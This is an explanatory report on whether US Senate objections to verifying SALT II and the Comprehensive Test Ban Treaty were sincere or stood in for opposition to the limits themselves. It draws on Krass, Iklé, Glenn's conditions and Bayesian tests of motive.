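# Senate objections to arms treaty verification: sincere doubts or opposition to the limits themselves?

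## What is treaty verification, and what did the Senate do with SALT II and the test ban?

Treaty verification means judging from evidence whether a country is keeping an agreement it has joined. Opponents of arms treaties in the United States Senate have repeatedly cited problems with verification. When the Senate considered the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty with the Soviet Union (SALT II) in 1979 and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, opponents argued that other countries could cheat without the United States finding out. The Senate consented to neither treaty.

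### Monitoring and verification

Verification means judging whether a country is complying with a treaty, based on evidence that monitoring collects by satellite, radar, seismometer or inspector. A satellite can photograph a new missile silo, but whether that silo breaks a treaty depends on what the treaty permits, how sure the analysts are and how much doubt a government will accept. According to *Verification*, a chapter in a 1985 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), assessing evidence is far more subjective than gathering it, and the political atmosphere always influences the assessment.

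In the 1970s the United States watched Soviet forces mainly through "national technical means", the diplomatic term for remote sensors that a state operates without entering the other side's territory. Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman described the American equipment in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper for a mock Senate hearing at Ohio State University. Photographic satellites could, at best, pick out objects between six inches and a foot across from 100 miles up. Radars on Pacific islands and in Alaska tracked missile tests. Other satellites intercepted telemetry, the radio signals that send a test missile's performance data to the ground. Analysts could use details such as fuel flow to estimate the missile's range and payload. Ground stations in Iran had also tracked Soviet tests, but the United States had lost them by the summer of 1979.

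Satellites can count silos and submarines because these are large and take a long time to build. But photographs don't show how many warheads a missile carries or how accurate it is, so analysts have to infer both from flight tests.

On-site inspection, in which inspectors visit the other side's territory or facilities, can fill some of these gaps, but governments dislike hosting it. Soviet negotiators tended to regard inspection without prior disarmament as spying. In the negotiating record that SIPRI's *The politics of verification* examined, 20 of 22 American verification proposals included some intrusive method, compared with six of nine Soviet ones. American enthusiasm also had limits. William Colby, a former CIA director, doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would enjoy having Soviet colonels walk through its secret workshops.

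### Adequate and effective verification

No monitoring system detects every violation, so a government needs a standard for how much detection is enough. Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter the standard was "adequate" verification, which meant the United States had to be able to detect any cheating that mattered militarily in time to respond. Congress wrote "adequate" into law in 1977. The House of Representatives had suggested "effective", but the Senate thought "adequate" was less ambiguous.

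Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defense, gave the best-known argument that SALT II met this standard. He described a "double bind" in which cheating too small to be noticed would also be too small to change the military balance, and so hardly worth the political damage of getting caught. If the cheating were large enough to change the balance, the United States would detect it early enough to act.

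Milburn and Watman put rough numbers on the second half of the argument. A new weapon goes through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and American sensors had a fair to excellent chance of detecting every stage except research. On the pessimistic assumption that the chance was only one in two at each of those four stages, the probability of a weapon escaping detection throughout would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. This calculation treats the stages as independent. A state that could conceal testing might also be good at concealing production, and the true probability would then be higher.

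The double bind also requires agreement about which violations matter, and Americans disagreed. SIPRI traced the split to rival ideas about nuclear strategy. People who thought that the ability to retaliate was enough to deter an attack could tolerate quite large shifts in the balance, and Brown's reasoning satisfied them. Others believed that even a modest lead in weapons gave a country political leverage, which made smaller violations dangerous. A third view, which SIPRI called "legalistic", was that even the slightest breach mattered, because it showed whether the other party could be trusted or tested whether the United States would object. The most demanding critics wanted proof that no cheating was taking place. No amount of evidence can provide that, because finding no violations is equally consistent with honesty and with good concealment.

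One senator told Brown that the word "adequately" bothered him, and wondered how Mrs Brown would react if she heard that her husband had been adequately faithful. Brown replied that it would depend on the alternative.

The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" with "effective" verification. Eugene Rostow, its first director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said the administration would first decide which limits were strategically important and then work out how to check them, even if national technical means alone could not do it. Besides catching real threats in time, it would seek rules that made ambiguous situations less likely. SIPRI considered the new word little more than a symbolic break with earlier presidents, since someone still had to decide how much ambiguity was tolerable. But it argued that restricting arms control to agreements that leave no ambiguity would rule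 out a comprehensive ban on nuclear testing.

### The two-thirds rule

The US Constitution lets the president make treaties only if two thirds of the senators present agree. With all 100 voting, that means 67, so 34 senators can block a treaty. One party rarely holds 67 seats, so a president almost always needs votes from the other party.

Amendments need only a simple majority, which gives opponents a second way to defeat a treaty. In the SALT II debate, senators sorted proposed changes into three categories: those that concerned only the United States, those the president had to report to Moscow but that needed no answer, and those that required Soviet agreement. Changes in the third category would have reopened the negotiations and were called killer amendments.

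### SALT II

President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It set the same ceilings for both countries on the vehicles that could carry nuclear weapons from one to the other. The text, in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, has four main ceilings, each covering some of the vehicles counted under the one before.

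| Ceiling | What counted towards it |
|---|---|
| 2,400, falling to 2,250 from 1 January 1981 | Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and submarine-launched missiles, heavy bombers, and long-range ballistic missiles carried by aircraft |
| 1,320 | Launchers and air-launched missiles with multiple warheads, plus bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles |
| 1,200 | Launchers and air-launched missiles with multiple warheads |
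| 820 | Launchers for land-based missiles with multiple warheads |

A country that deployed all 1,200 multiple-warhead missiles could therefore have 120 bombers with cruise missiles, and would have to give up a missile for each additional bomber. The treaty also restricted improvements to weapons. Each side could test and deploy only one new type of land-based intercontinental missile, which had to be light and carry no more than ten warheads. The treaty was to run until the end of 1985.

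What the treaties counted depended heavily on what satellites could see. The Congressional Research Service (1982), which advises Congress, noted that the first SALT agreement capped launchers instead of missiles or warheads partly because monitoring was limited, and that SALT II added counting rules for the same reason. Under one such rule, any launcher of a type developed and tested for multiple-warhead missiles counted as a multiple-warhead launcher, whatever missile it held.

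SALT II did not provide for on-site inspection. Each side would rely on its own national technical means of verification, and promised not to interfere with the other's or impede them through deliberate concealment. Questions about compliance would go to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body created in 1972.

*Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979), published by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that October, assessed how well the United States could monitor SALT II. It concluded that the United States could monitor most of the counting limits with high or high-moderate confidence, most of the limits on quality with high to moderate confidence, and some provisions with only low confidence. The committee expected Soviet concealment to continue, and warned that changes in Soviet practice, some of them legal under the treaty, could make monitoring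 harder. It also found that the treaty on balance made Soviet forces easier to monitor, because without it Moscow could hide whatever it liked. The confidence ratings described how uncertain the measurements were, and the committee said expressly that they did not indicate how much that uncertainty mattered militarily. Each senator therefore had to judge whether verification was adequate. A White House (1979) statement of 5 October nonetheless presented the findings as support for the administration's view that the treaty was adequately verifiable.

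Two other committees examined the treaty. The Foreign Relations Committee opened its hearings in July, when a final vote seemed possible by November, according to NZPA-Reuter's *S.A.L.T. fight starts*. From 15 October the committee worked through proposed amendments almost daily. The administration had commitments from eight of the 15 members to oppose killer amendments, and none passed. The committee then approved the treaty by 9 votes to 6, according to *SALT III Emerging Out of SALT II* (1979), published by the Federation of American Scientists, which favoured deeper cuts. The Armed Services Committee, which held hearings from July to October, was much less friendly. On 20 December ten of its 17 members voted to adopt a report finding that the treaty as it stood was not in the interest of national security, and the other seven voted "present".

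The full Senate was already behind schedule when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in late December 1979. On 3 January, the White House (1980) announced that Carter had asked the majority leader, Robert Byrd of West Virginia, to delay floor consideration of SALT II. Carter still thought the treaty served American security, but considered a debate inappropriate after the invasion.

Whether SALT II would otherwise have passed is uncertain. FAS had predicted in December that it would probably pass with slight changes. But Mohr (1980) reported in the New York Times article *Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway* that informal polls of undecided senators had pointed to a serious possibility of defeat even before the crises in Iran and Afghanistan. Edward Rowny, a general who had served on the negotiating team and then opposed the treaty, estimated in an interview printed in the U.S. Army Corps of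 Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny* that it had about 55 votes, a majority but about a dozen short of what Carter needed.

Carter did not withdraw the treaty, and it stayed on the Senate's calendar, but the Senate never voted on it. Both countries still kept to its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group.

### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

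The test ban is simpler. Each party agrees not to carry out any nuclear weapon test or any other nuclear explosion, of any size, anywhere. A 1963 treaty already barred its members from testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so the main addition was a ban on underground tests. President Bill Clinton was the first national leader to sign, in September 1996, and sent the treaty to the Senate a year later.

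SALT II left monitoring to each country's own sensors, but the test ban called for an international network of 321 stations. Of these, 170 detect seismic vibrations, 11 detect sound waves in the oceans, 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 sample the air for radioactive particles. The network sends its data to a centre in Vienna, which shares them with the member states. The states themselves decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

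If an event looks suspicious, any party may request a challenge inspection, using evidence from the network or from its own national technical means. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty organisation's Executive Council must approve the request. Inspectors may then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, and the country has no right to refuse. No inspection can take place until the treaty enters into force, which requires 44 named countries to ratify it. By October 1999 only 26 had done so.

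Seismology allows more exact statements about detection than most kinds of monitoring. A seismometer's chance of registering an explosion depends on how strong the signal is compared with the background noise, and signals weaken with distance in a known way. Scientists can therefore calculate the probability that a network will detect an explosion of a given size. SIPRI pointed out in 1985 that this calculation does not settle how high the probability should be. A government that wants assurance might insist on 90 per cent, while one that cares mainly about deterrence might accept 30 per cent, reasoning that this chance of exposure would put off most cheats.

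The Senate voted on the test ban treaty on 13 October 1999, after the Republican leadership turned down a request from more than half the senators to postpone the vote. The treaty received 48 votes, 19 short of the 67 it needed, and 51 senators voted against it. Four Republicans joined 44 of the 45 Democrats in favour. The remaining Democrat, Robert Byrd, who had led the Senate in 1979, voted "present". It was the first time in the nuclear age that the Senate had rejected an arms control agreement, according to *Senate Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved* (Dannheisser, 1999), a report for the US government's information service.

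Verification was a leading complaint against both treaties. In May 1979, a month before SALT II was signed in Vienna, Byrd named two debates likely to decide the vote, one over verification and the other over whether the treaty gave Moscow a hidden advantage (*Carter Calls for Senate Ratification*, The Harvard Crimson). In 1999, critics called the test ban unverifiable and said it would make the American arsenal harder to maintain. A senator who complains that a treaty cannot be verified may be ready to vote for it once monitoring improves, or may intend to vote against it however good the monitoring is. This report asks which kind of senator stopped these two treaties.

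## How can a sincere verification objection be told from a stand-in?

Allan Krass, who wrote the 1985 SIPRI study, thought that American officials often voiced worries about verification "as surrogates for more substantive objections to agreements". He was writing about rivalry between government agencies, but the same suspicion applies to senators. One of his examples was the Reagan administration's claim that a ban on anti-satellite weapons could not be verified. A 1984 newspaper analysis concluded that many officials who opposed an agreement disliked the very idea of one, and other analysts made a strong case that the United States could verify it. Krass also believed that genuine concerns remained about the great majority of arms control proposals, and he called the line between real and spurious worries "shifting and indistinct".

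An objection is a stand-in if removing it would not change the speaker's position, because another reason drives it. If most complaints about verification were stand-ins, the long arguments over inspectors and seismometers would hardly matter. The political scientist Nancy Gallagher disagreed with that view. Her doctoral thesis, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), criticised earlier work for treating the politics of verification as derivative. Her later book, *The Politics of Verification* (1999), followed the test ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. She found that American assumptions about verification themselves made stable agreement harder to reach.

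Gallagher saw ratification as slow coalition building among people with conflicting interests and ideas, who settle for compromises on verification. On that account, a complaint can begin as a stand-in and still defeat a treaty by persuading senators who take it at face value. Gallagher had a stake in the question, since in 2000 she was executive director of a task force that sought bipartisan support for ratifying the test ban.

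### Why a senator might call a treaty unverifiable

The simplest explanation for a verification objection is that the senator is sincere. In the published exchange *Wellen and Ford*, Christopher Ford, a conservative who has worked on verification at the State Department, argued that Americans need arms treaties mainly with countries that may wish them harm, because they wouldn't worry much about the weapons of a country they thought had good intentions. Since they assume that the United States will keep its own promises, they have to be "bloody sure" that the other party will too. A senator who reasons like this may be a conditional opponent, one who would accept the agreement if verification were good enough.

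Ford's reasoning also explains why general scepticism about arms control is poor evidence of bad faith. A senator who distrusts Moscow would both doubt the value of treaties and worry about cheating.

Other senators would reject the agreement however well the United States could verify it, and for them the complaint is a useful argument. Negotiators have used demands for inspection in a similar way. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in the first SALT talks, recalled that President Nixon told the delegation "to raise the flag of on-site inspection" if the Soviets proposed a ban on multiple-warhead missiles. Smith thought Nixon must have known that Moscow was very unlikely to agree. One historian uses the term "onus-shifting" for making an offer so that the other side takes the blame for refusing it.

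A senator may also have several reasons for opposing a treaty, each sufficient alone. For example, a senator might sincerely believe that the Soviet Union would cheat on SALT II, that the ceilings favour Moscow anyway, and that the treaty would lull Americans into spending too little on defence. Perfect monitoring would resolve only the first concern, and the senator would still vote against the treaty.

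Some distrust is so deep that no evidence would relieve it. Krass borrowed the analyst G. C. Buchan's names for the rival American views of which violations matter. The "substantive" school is satisfied by Harold Brown's double bind. The "legalistic" school is concerned with every breach, which requires much closer monitoring and so produces more false alarms. The "metaphysical" school presumes cheating and wants proof of its absence. Amrom Katz, who wrote a sceptical study of SALT verification for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, supplied its motto: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." That is true by definition, and would be true even if the Soviets had hidden nothing.

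Krass described a monitoring scheme that shows how evidence can do little to change a firm prior belief. A country moves a permitted number of missile launchers around a much larger number of shelters, and opens some shelters at random so that the other side can look inside by satellite. Suppose, with invented figures, that a treaty allows 100 launchers among 1,000 shelters and the country opens 50. The other side should see five launchers on average if the country is honest, and seven or eight if it has 50 illegal launchers as well. The chance of seeing exactly six is about 16 per cent if the country is honest and about 14 per cent if it is cheating. After seeing six, an analyst who was 90 per cent sure of cheating should be 89 per cent sure, and one who was 10 per cent sure should be 9 per cent sure.

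Opening the shelters repeatedly would eventually tell the two cases apart, provided that every launcher is in a shelter. Katz had a different worry, arguing that American intelligence had succeeded only because the Soviets had not made its job impossible, so its record did not show how it would do against missiles they were really trying to hide. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, seems to have been similarly hard to reassure. A study of his public statements found no correlation between how the Soviet Union behaved and what he thought of it. A senator with that outlook could be entirely sincere in worrying about cheating and still firmly oppose a treaty.

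The last explanation concerns what happens after a violation is detected. Fred Iklé, who later headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised it in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961). He had already argued in a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), that the risk of detection will not deter a cheat who expects to gain on balance even if caught.

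A simple formula captures the point. Let *p* be the probability of detection, *G* the gain from cheating undetected and *L* the loss the cheat suffers if caught. The expected gain from cheating is then

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*

Iklé distinguished between responses that only restore the military position that would have existed without the treaty and responses that go further and punish. If the injured country only restores that position, the cheat's loss, *L*, is zero, and the cheat gains on average unless detection is certain. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter a cheat who faces a 90 per cent chance of detection, the loss has to be more than a ninth of the gain. At 30 per cent, it has to be more than 2.3 times the gain.

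Iklé was pessimistic that democracies would impose such losses. Punishment would mean higher defence spending and a greater risk of an arms race, and it might endanger other policies the injured country valued. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, complained that opponents of arms control quote Iklé's title as though it were rhetorical, when Iklé had gone through the possible responses one by one. But Roberts's own survey of the next 40 years gave the pessimists some support, because he found few cases in which a violator had returned to compliance without a change of regime. Ford similarly argued in New Paradigms Forum's *Some Thoughts on Modern Arms Control Challenges* that good verification has little point if a government isn't willing to act on a violation.

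These explanations differ in whether the critic means the complaint and in whether better monitoring would help.

| Why the senator says "unverifiable" | Does the senator mean it? | Would better monitoring change the vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about detecting cheating | Yes | Yes, if it were good enough |
| Stand-in for another objection | Perhaps not | No |
| Several reasons, each sufficient | Yes | No |
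| Distrust that no evidence would relieve | Yes | No |
| Doubt about enforcement | Yes | No, though a credible plan to respond might |

A senator can therefore have sincere doubts about verification and still be impossible to persuade. Proof that opponents were honest about their doubts would not show that better satellites could have won them over.

### How much a statement or a vote reveals

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows why the complaint by itself is weak evidence. In its simplest form, with two possible explanations, it is

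odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if sincere ÷ chance of the evidence if a stand-in)

Suppose a senator opposes a treaty and is equally likely to be motivated by doubts about verification or by some other reason. The percentages below are illustrative, and no one has measured them.

| Evidence | Chance if sincere | Chance if a stand-in | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the treaty unverifiable | 95% | 80% | 1.19 |
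| Votes for a comparable treaty with weaker monitoring | 15% | 60% | 0.25 |

Almost all sincere critics will say that the treaty is unverifiable, but so will most critics with another motive, because it is a respectable objection. Hearing it therefore raises the probability that the senator is sincere only from 50 to 54 per cent, or odds of 1.19 to 1. If the senator then votes for a comparable treaty that is harder to monitor, those odds are multiplied by 0.25, to about 0.3 to 1, and the probability falls to 23 per cent. A vote against that treaty would raise it to 72 per cent.

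The vote is informative only if the treaties are comparable. If the other treaty banned a weapon that hardly anyone wanted, a sincere critic might well accept weak monitoring. If the chance of that is 50 per cent instead of 15, the probability that the objection is sincere stays at about 50 per cent after the vote. The calculation also assumes that a senator's statement doesn't affect the later vote, but it might, since politicians dislike looking inconsistent.

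Statements of distrust are even weaker evidence of motive than complaints about verification. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved SALT II, yet its report opened the discussion of verification by saying that the United States could not trust the Russians to comply. William Colby, the former CIA director, said much the same while supporting arms control. Krass called such statements a "credibility ritual". When supporters and opponents use the same words, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

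Supporters' claims deserve the same scrutiny. In an earlier chapter of the SIPRI study, Krass complained about both enthusiasts who reassured the public that satellites could read car number plates from 200 kilometres up and alarmists who imagined bizarre ways to cheat.

The conclusion also depends on what a person believed beforehand. Roberts wrote that at the extremes of the Cold War debate, some people took it for granted that totalitarian states would cheat, while others assumed that anyone alleging a violation was acting in bad faith. Someone who begins 95 per cent sure that a complaint is a stand-in would still be 88 per cent sure after seeing the senator vote against both treaties, so changing that person's mind takes several kinds of evidence.

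### Five tests

Five questions about a critic's record produce more useful evidence than the complaint itself:

1. Does the critic say that they would oppose the treaty even if it were verifiable?
2. Does the critic ask for specific remedies, and accept them when they are on offer?
3. Does the critic ask the same of treaties they like?
4. Does the critic's position move when monitoring improves?
5. Does the critic pay a political price for the position?

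The most direct evidence of a stand-in is an outright statement of opposition to the limits themselves. In 1983 a scientist at Livermore, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, argued against a test ban in *Physics Today* without mentioning verification. The scientist's reasons, military security and technical progress, would apply even to a perfectly verifiable ban. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator from Wyoming who had been a congressional adviser to the SALT negotiations, came close to doing the same. The summary of his article on Soviet violations described much of the debate as "quibbling over technical and legalistic trivia" and gave the fundamental issue as the state of American military strength after two decades of arms control.

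Such statements show that the critic has another reason for opposing the treaty, but they don't show that the worry about cheating is insincere. Wallop clearly thought the violations were real. Silence about other reasons is also weak evidence, because a politician who would reject any version of a treaty has little to gain from admitting it.

Critics who want a verifiable treaty should be able to say what would make it verifiable, and willingness to change a demand in negotiation is a good sign of sincerity. In the test ban talks of the early 1960s, the United States at first wanted 20 on-site inspections a year. It came down to eight and then seven, and was privately ready to accept six, while the Soviet Union offered three. The two sides still disagreed about how inspections would work, so the gap was wider than these numbers, but the American reductions look like real bargaining. Nixon's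 instruction on multiple-warhead missiles looks different, because Smith believed it would serve its purpose only if it was refused.

Critics can sincerely demand verification measures that are impossible to negotiate. In New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing*, Ford described a tension between "verifiability" and "negotiability", in which the measures that would give the most assurance may be ones the other country will never accept. How critics respond once the other side agrees to their demands is therefore better evidence of sincerity than how much they demand. Even then, a senator who knows the treaty will fail can accept a remedy without any risk that the limits will take effect.

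The Bayesian example illustrates a test of consistency across treaties, and the main difficulty in applying it is finding a fair comparison. The United States joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention although it provides for little more than consultation when one party suspects another of a violation. In 1976 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency defended this by arguing that germ weapons were of doubtful military use and that having them would not significantly affect the balance between nuclear powers. By that reasoning, a senator could consistently vote for the convention and then demand much stricter monitoring of missiles. Party loyalty also complicates the comparison. A senator may set aside doubts about verification to support a president of their own party, which shows that the doubts can be outweighed but not that they are invented.

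Changes in monitoring are the closest thing to an experiment, because a sincere doubt about detection ought to shrink when detection improves. Krass thought something like this had happened to official American policy between about 1960 and 1980, when the government became more flexible about on-site inspection, largely because satellites and other remote sensors had improved.

But politics can change while the technology is improving, and Krass believed that changes in political relations affected attitudes to verification far more than the reverse. In 1976 an outside panel known as Team B challenged the CIA's estimates of Soviet missile accuracy and military spending. The agency's estimates shifted markedly afterwards, while Washington was losing faith in détente. Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine (1993) found both influences at work when Washington and Moscow renegotiated the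 verification terms of two treaties limiting underground explosions between 1982 and 1990. The talks changed attitudes to Soviet compliance and also showed how people could misuse technical arguments for political ends.

A critic who still objects after monitoring improves could be using verification as a stand-in for opposition to the limits themselves. But the critic could also doubt that anyone would punish a violation, or have had a second reason all along that was enough to oppose the treaty. The improvement has to address the critic's particular complaint, since better seismometers wouldn't reassure someone worried about missile accuracy.

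The last question is whether the critic risks anything by taking the position. A senator risks little by opposing a treaty that their own voters and party leaders also oppose. But having an interest in the outcome doesn't necessarily make a critic dishonest. Krass noted that the weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing, and that in 1959 and 1960 opponents of a test ban promoted the idea of muffling an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but he did not conclude that the scientists lacked integrity. Seismic data have wide margins of error, and an honest person can settle on the interpretation that suits their employer. A method of evasion may also work even if someone devised it to defeat a treaty.

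Taking a political risk shows that a critic cares, but not necessarily about verification. A Democrat who broke with Carter over SALT II took such a risk, but might have done so because of the missile ceilings. The most informative risk is one that only a concern about verification would explain, such as voting for a treaty against the wishes of one's own party once the monitoring has been fixed.

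## What were the opponents of SALT II objecting to?

Most of the leading opponents of SALT II had objections that better monitoring could not have removed. They thought the treaty left Moscow too many large missiles, wanted more defence spending first, or refused to separate arms control from Soviet conduct in Africa and Cuba. Many of them also called the treaty unverifiable, with good reason in 1979, because the United States had just lost two important posts for monitoring Soviet missile tests. John Glenn of Ohio, a Democratic senator and former astronaut, is the clearest example of an opponent who seems to have objected mainly because of that loss.

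### The listening posts in Iran

The CIA ran the two posts in northern Iran, near the Soviet border, until the revolution there shut them down in early 1979. Their radar and listening equipment tracked Soviet missiles at low altitude, soon after launch. According to Time's *Spies in the Sky* (1979), the posts and satellites together had let the United States monitor most Soviet missile tests and work out a weapon's length, diameter and launch weight.

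Analysts needed those measurements to check the limit of one new type of intercontinental missile. If the Soviets changed a key characteristic of an existing missile by more than 5 per cent, the missile would count as new. On a missile 2.5 metres wide, 5 per cent is 12.5 centimetres, less than the smallest detail visible in the best satellite photographs, which was about 15 centimetres. Photographs also can't show what a missile weighs.

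Soviet encryption made the problem worse. If Moscow scrambled the telemetry from a test, even a well-placed antenna would pick up signals that nobody could read. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) gave the example of the SS-20, a mobile intermediate-range missile. Critics charged that the Soviets had encrypted its telemetry. American analysts later decoded it and concluded that the missile had flown with about 2,000 pounds of ballast. With fuel in place of the ballast, it would have had intercontinental range.

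Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact* reports that in the last months of the talks, American negotiators insisted that the Soviets leave the most essential data readable. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the treaty's ban on deliberate concealment still allowed lesser measures that could hinder monitoring.

In April 1979, Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave the administration's answer in a statement printed with The New York Times' *Brown Sees Pact to Curtail Arms Verifiable by '80* (1979). He said that recovering everything the Iranian posts had supplied would take until 1983 or 1984, but that recovering enough to verify the treaty adequately would take only about a year. Each new or modified Soviet missile needed about 20 flight tests over several years, so American sensors could miss some flights and still learn enough from the others.

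This argument assumes that every flight offers an independent chance to collect good data. If, to use an invented figure, the remaining sensors had a 30 per cent chance of getting good data from any one flight, the chance of getting none from 20 flights would be 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. If analysts needed good data from at least five of those flights, their chance of success would be about 76 per cent. But if the Iranian posts had covered a part of the flight that no other sensor could observe, 20 tests would reveal no more about that part than one.

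The argument over substitutes was largely about this gap. *The Battle Over Verification* (1979) is a pair of newspaper articles by Paul Bennett of the Union of Concerned Scientists and Charles Kupperman of the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group campaigning against the treaty. Bennett thought the United States could quickly make up for the loss, while Kupperman thought stopgaps could not replace the posts.

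| Substitute | What it offered | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| U-2 aircraft near the Soviet border | Signals from missile tests | Limited room for equipment, and Turkey wanted Soviet consent to the flights, according to Kupperman |
| Better equipment at stations in Turkey | Tracking of missiles as they climbed | Farther from the tests than the Iranian posts |
| Radar in the Aleutian Islands | Tracks of descending warheads, which helped analysts estimate how much weight a missile could carry | Covered the end of the flight |
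| More satellites to intercept signals | An end to dependence on ground stations | Would take years |

Turkey's position meant that the United States might need Soviet permission for surveillance flights, one of its means of checking on the Soviets. Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, told Soviet leaders in the summer of 1979 that many senators were worried about restrictions on these flights, according to NZPA-Reuter.

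The treaty's opponents were raising a real problem with verification. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. spy eyes blinkered by loss of Iran posts* reported that Stansfield Turner, the CIA director, had said publicly that losing the posts impaired the American ability to detect cheating. According to *U.S. Says Arms Talks Have Now Resolved Virtually All Issues*, White House aides privately criticised him for giving a Senate committee his estimate of what the United States could monitor. They also worried about his reluctance to say in public whether the treaty was verifiable. The White House wanted the treaty ratified, so its irritation is good evidence that the doubts inside the government were real.

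### John Glenn's conditions

Glenn had been pressing the subject since early 1977, two years before the Iranian revolution. According to Platt's *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance* (1982), a RAND paper on how the Carter administration handled the Senate, Glenn asked in November 1977 for "a simple matrix" showing how well the United States could verify the limits on each kind of weapon. A middle-level State Department official delivered the table in June 1978 as the work of technical experts, without the backing of the president, the Joint Chiefs of Staff or the CIA director. Experts who disagreed with its numbers could disown it later. Platt thought this treatment added to Glenn's doubts.

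In 1979 *Time* described Glenn as fundamentally in favour of SALT but ready to vote against it unless he was convinced that the United States could check Soviet compliance. By July he was considering three reservations. One concerned the encryption of telemetry, which he wanted Moscow to stop. If it would not, he suggested that the United States might encrypt the same kinds of data (Marsh, 1979, *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*). Another would have required the administration to tell Congress whenever it took a complaint about possible cheating to the joint Standing Consultative Commission. He also wanted Moscow to give advance notice of all its intercontinental missile tests.

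Advance notice of Soviet missile tests would have directly addressed the loss of the Iranian posts. If the Pentagon knew when a test was coming, it could position as many satellites, aircraft and ships as possible to watch it. The United States already announced its own tests, mainly because its missiles flew over international waters. But the requirement would also have bound Moscow, and State Department aides thought the Soviets would very probably refuse.

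The Foreign Relations Committee rejected Glenn's proposals in a secret session in October. One would have barred the Soviet Union from impeding American monitoring of its telemetry. The other, which would have required notice of tests inside Soviet territory, lost 10 to 5, according to Guidry (1979), in *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd*. The administration regarded both as killer amendments. Glenn said afterwards that his vote still depended on whether the United States could rebuild the capability it had lost, and that he hoped to support the treaty that year. He voted against SALT II when the committee approved it.

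Glenn's objections look sincere by most of the tests. He asked for specific remedies that addressed his complaint, raised the issue before it became a popular argument against the treaty, and opposed a president of his own party. Some doubt remains, because he may have known that Moscow would reject the notice requirement. His condition was also vague. If he wanted everything the Iranian posts had provided, then by Brown's estimate he would have had to wait until 1983 or 1984 for a treaty that expired in 1985. If he would have settled for Brown's "adequate" level, he might have voted yes in 1980. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the debate before it became clear which he meant.

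### Officials and senators who stopped worrying about verification

Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow, shows how a conditional position could change. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in July 1979 that he had withheld his support because of the loss of the Iranian posts and because he couldn't get a full intelligence briefing abroad. After briefings in Washington, he was satisfied that the Soviets could not commit a militarily significant violation undetected (*The SALT II Treaty*, 1979). Toon distrusted Moscow as much as many opponents did, and said that no agreement with the Soviets could rest on trust. But he worked for the administration, so changing his mind was easier for him than refusing to support the treaty.

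Two Democratic senators, James Exon of Nebraska and Joseph Biden of Delaware, also decided that summer that the treaty was verifiable. So did Barry Goldwater, the Arizona Republican who was vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee. Marsh wrote that Goldwater had changed his mind since March, partly because of what he knew about electronics. Goldwater had reviewed the committee's 14-volume study of verification. He still intended to vote against the treaty.

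Goldwater's doubts about verification were apparently real, because he dropped them after studying the evidence. Dropping them did not change his vote, so better monitoring would not have won him over. A less candid senator in the same position could have kept calling the treaty unverifiable, and outsiders could not have distinguished him from a senator with sincere doubts.

Senators with access to secret information also disagreed about whether the treaty could be verified. Goldwater, Biden, Henry Jackson of Washington and Jake Garn of Utah all sat on the Intelligence Committee. Garn told an audience in the spring of 1979 that the treaty could not be verified, while Biden and Goldwater decided by July that it could. They were judging the same American sensors but disagreed about how much uncertainty was acceptable.

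### Heavy missiles, silos and bombers

Jackson, a Democrat, was the Senate's leading critic of strategic arms agreements, and his main demand predated the Iranian revolution. When the Senate approved the first SALT agreement in 1972, it adopted his amendment requiring the next treaty to be equal for both sides, according to the film *The United States and SALT* (1979). At the time, the Soviet Union had about three intercontinental missiles for every two American ones.

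Carter's officials tried hard to win Jackson over, and Platt listed three concessions they made. They included a number of Jackson's ideas in a proposal to Moscow in March 1977, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance agreed to meet Jackson's subcommittee every two weeks, and Carter reappointed Edward Rowny, Jackson's choice, as the Joint Chiefs' representative at the talks. None of this secured Jackson's vote. The March 1977 proposal did harm, because critics measured every later compromise against it. By the spring of 1979, before Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty, Time reported that most people regarded Jackson as firmly opposed.

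SALT II met the demand for equality in one sense, by giving both countries the same ceilings on launchers, but Jackson's allies answered that the launchers themselves were not equal. The Soviet Union could keep 308 SS-18s, very large missiles that could each carry ten warheads, and the treaty allowed the United States no missiles of that size. The treaty also left out the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that might be able to reach the United States. Even the Joint Chiefs, who called the treaty a modest but useful step, recommended counting it.

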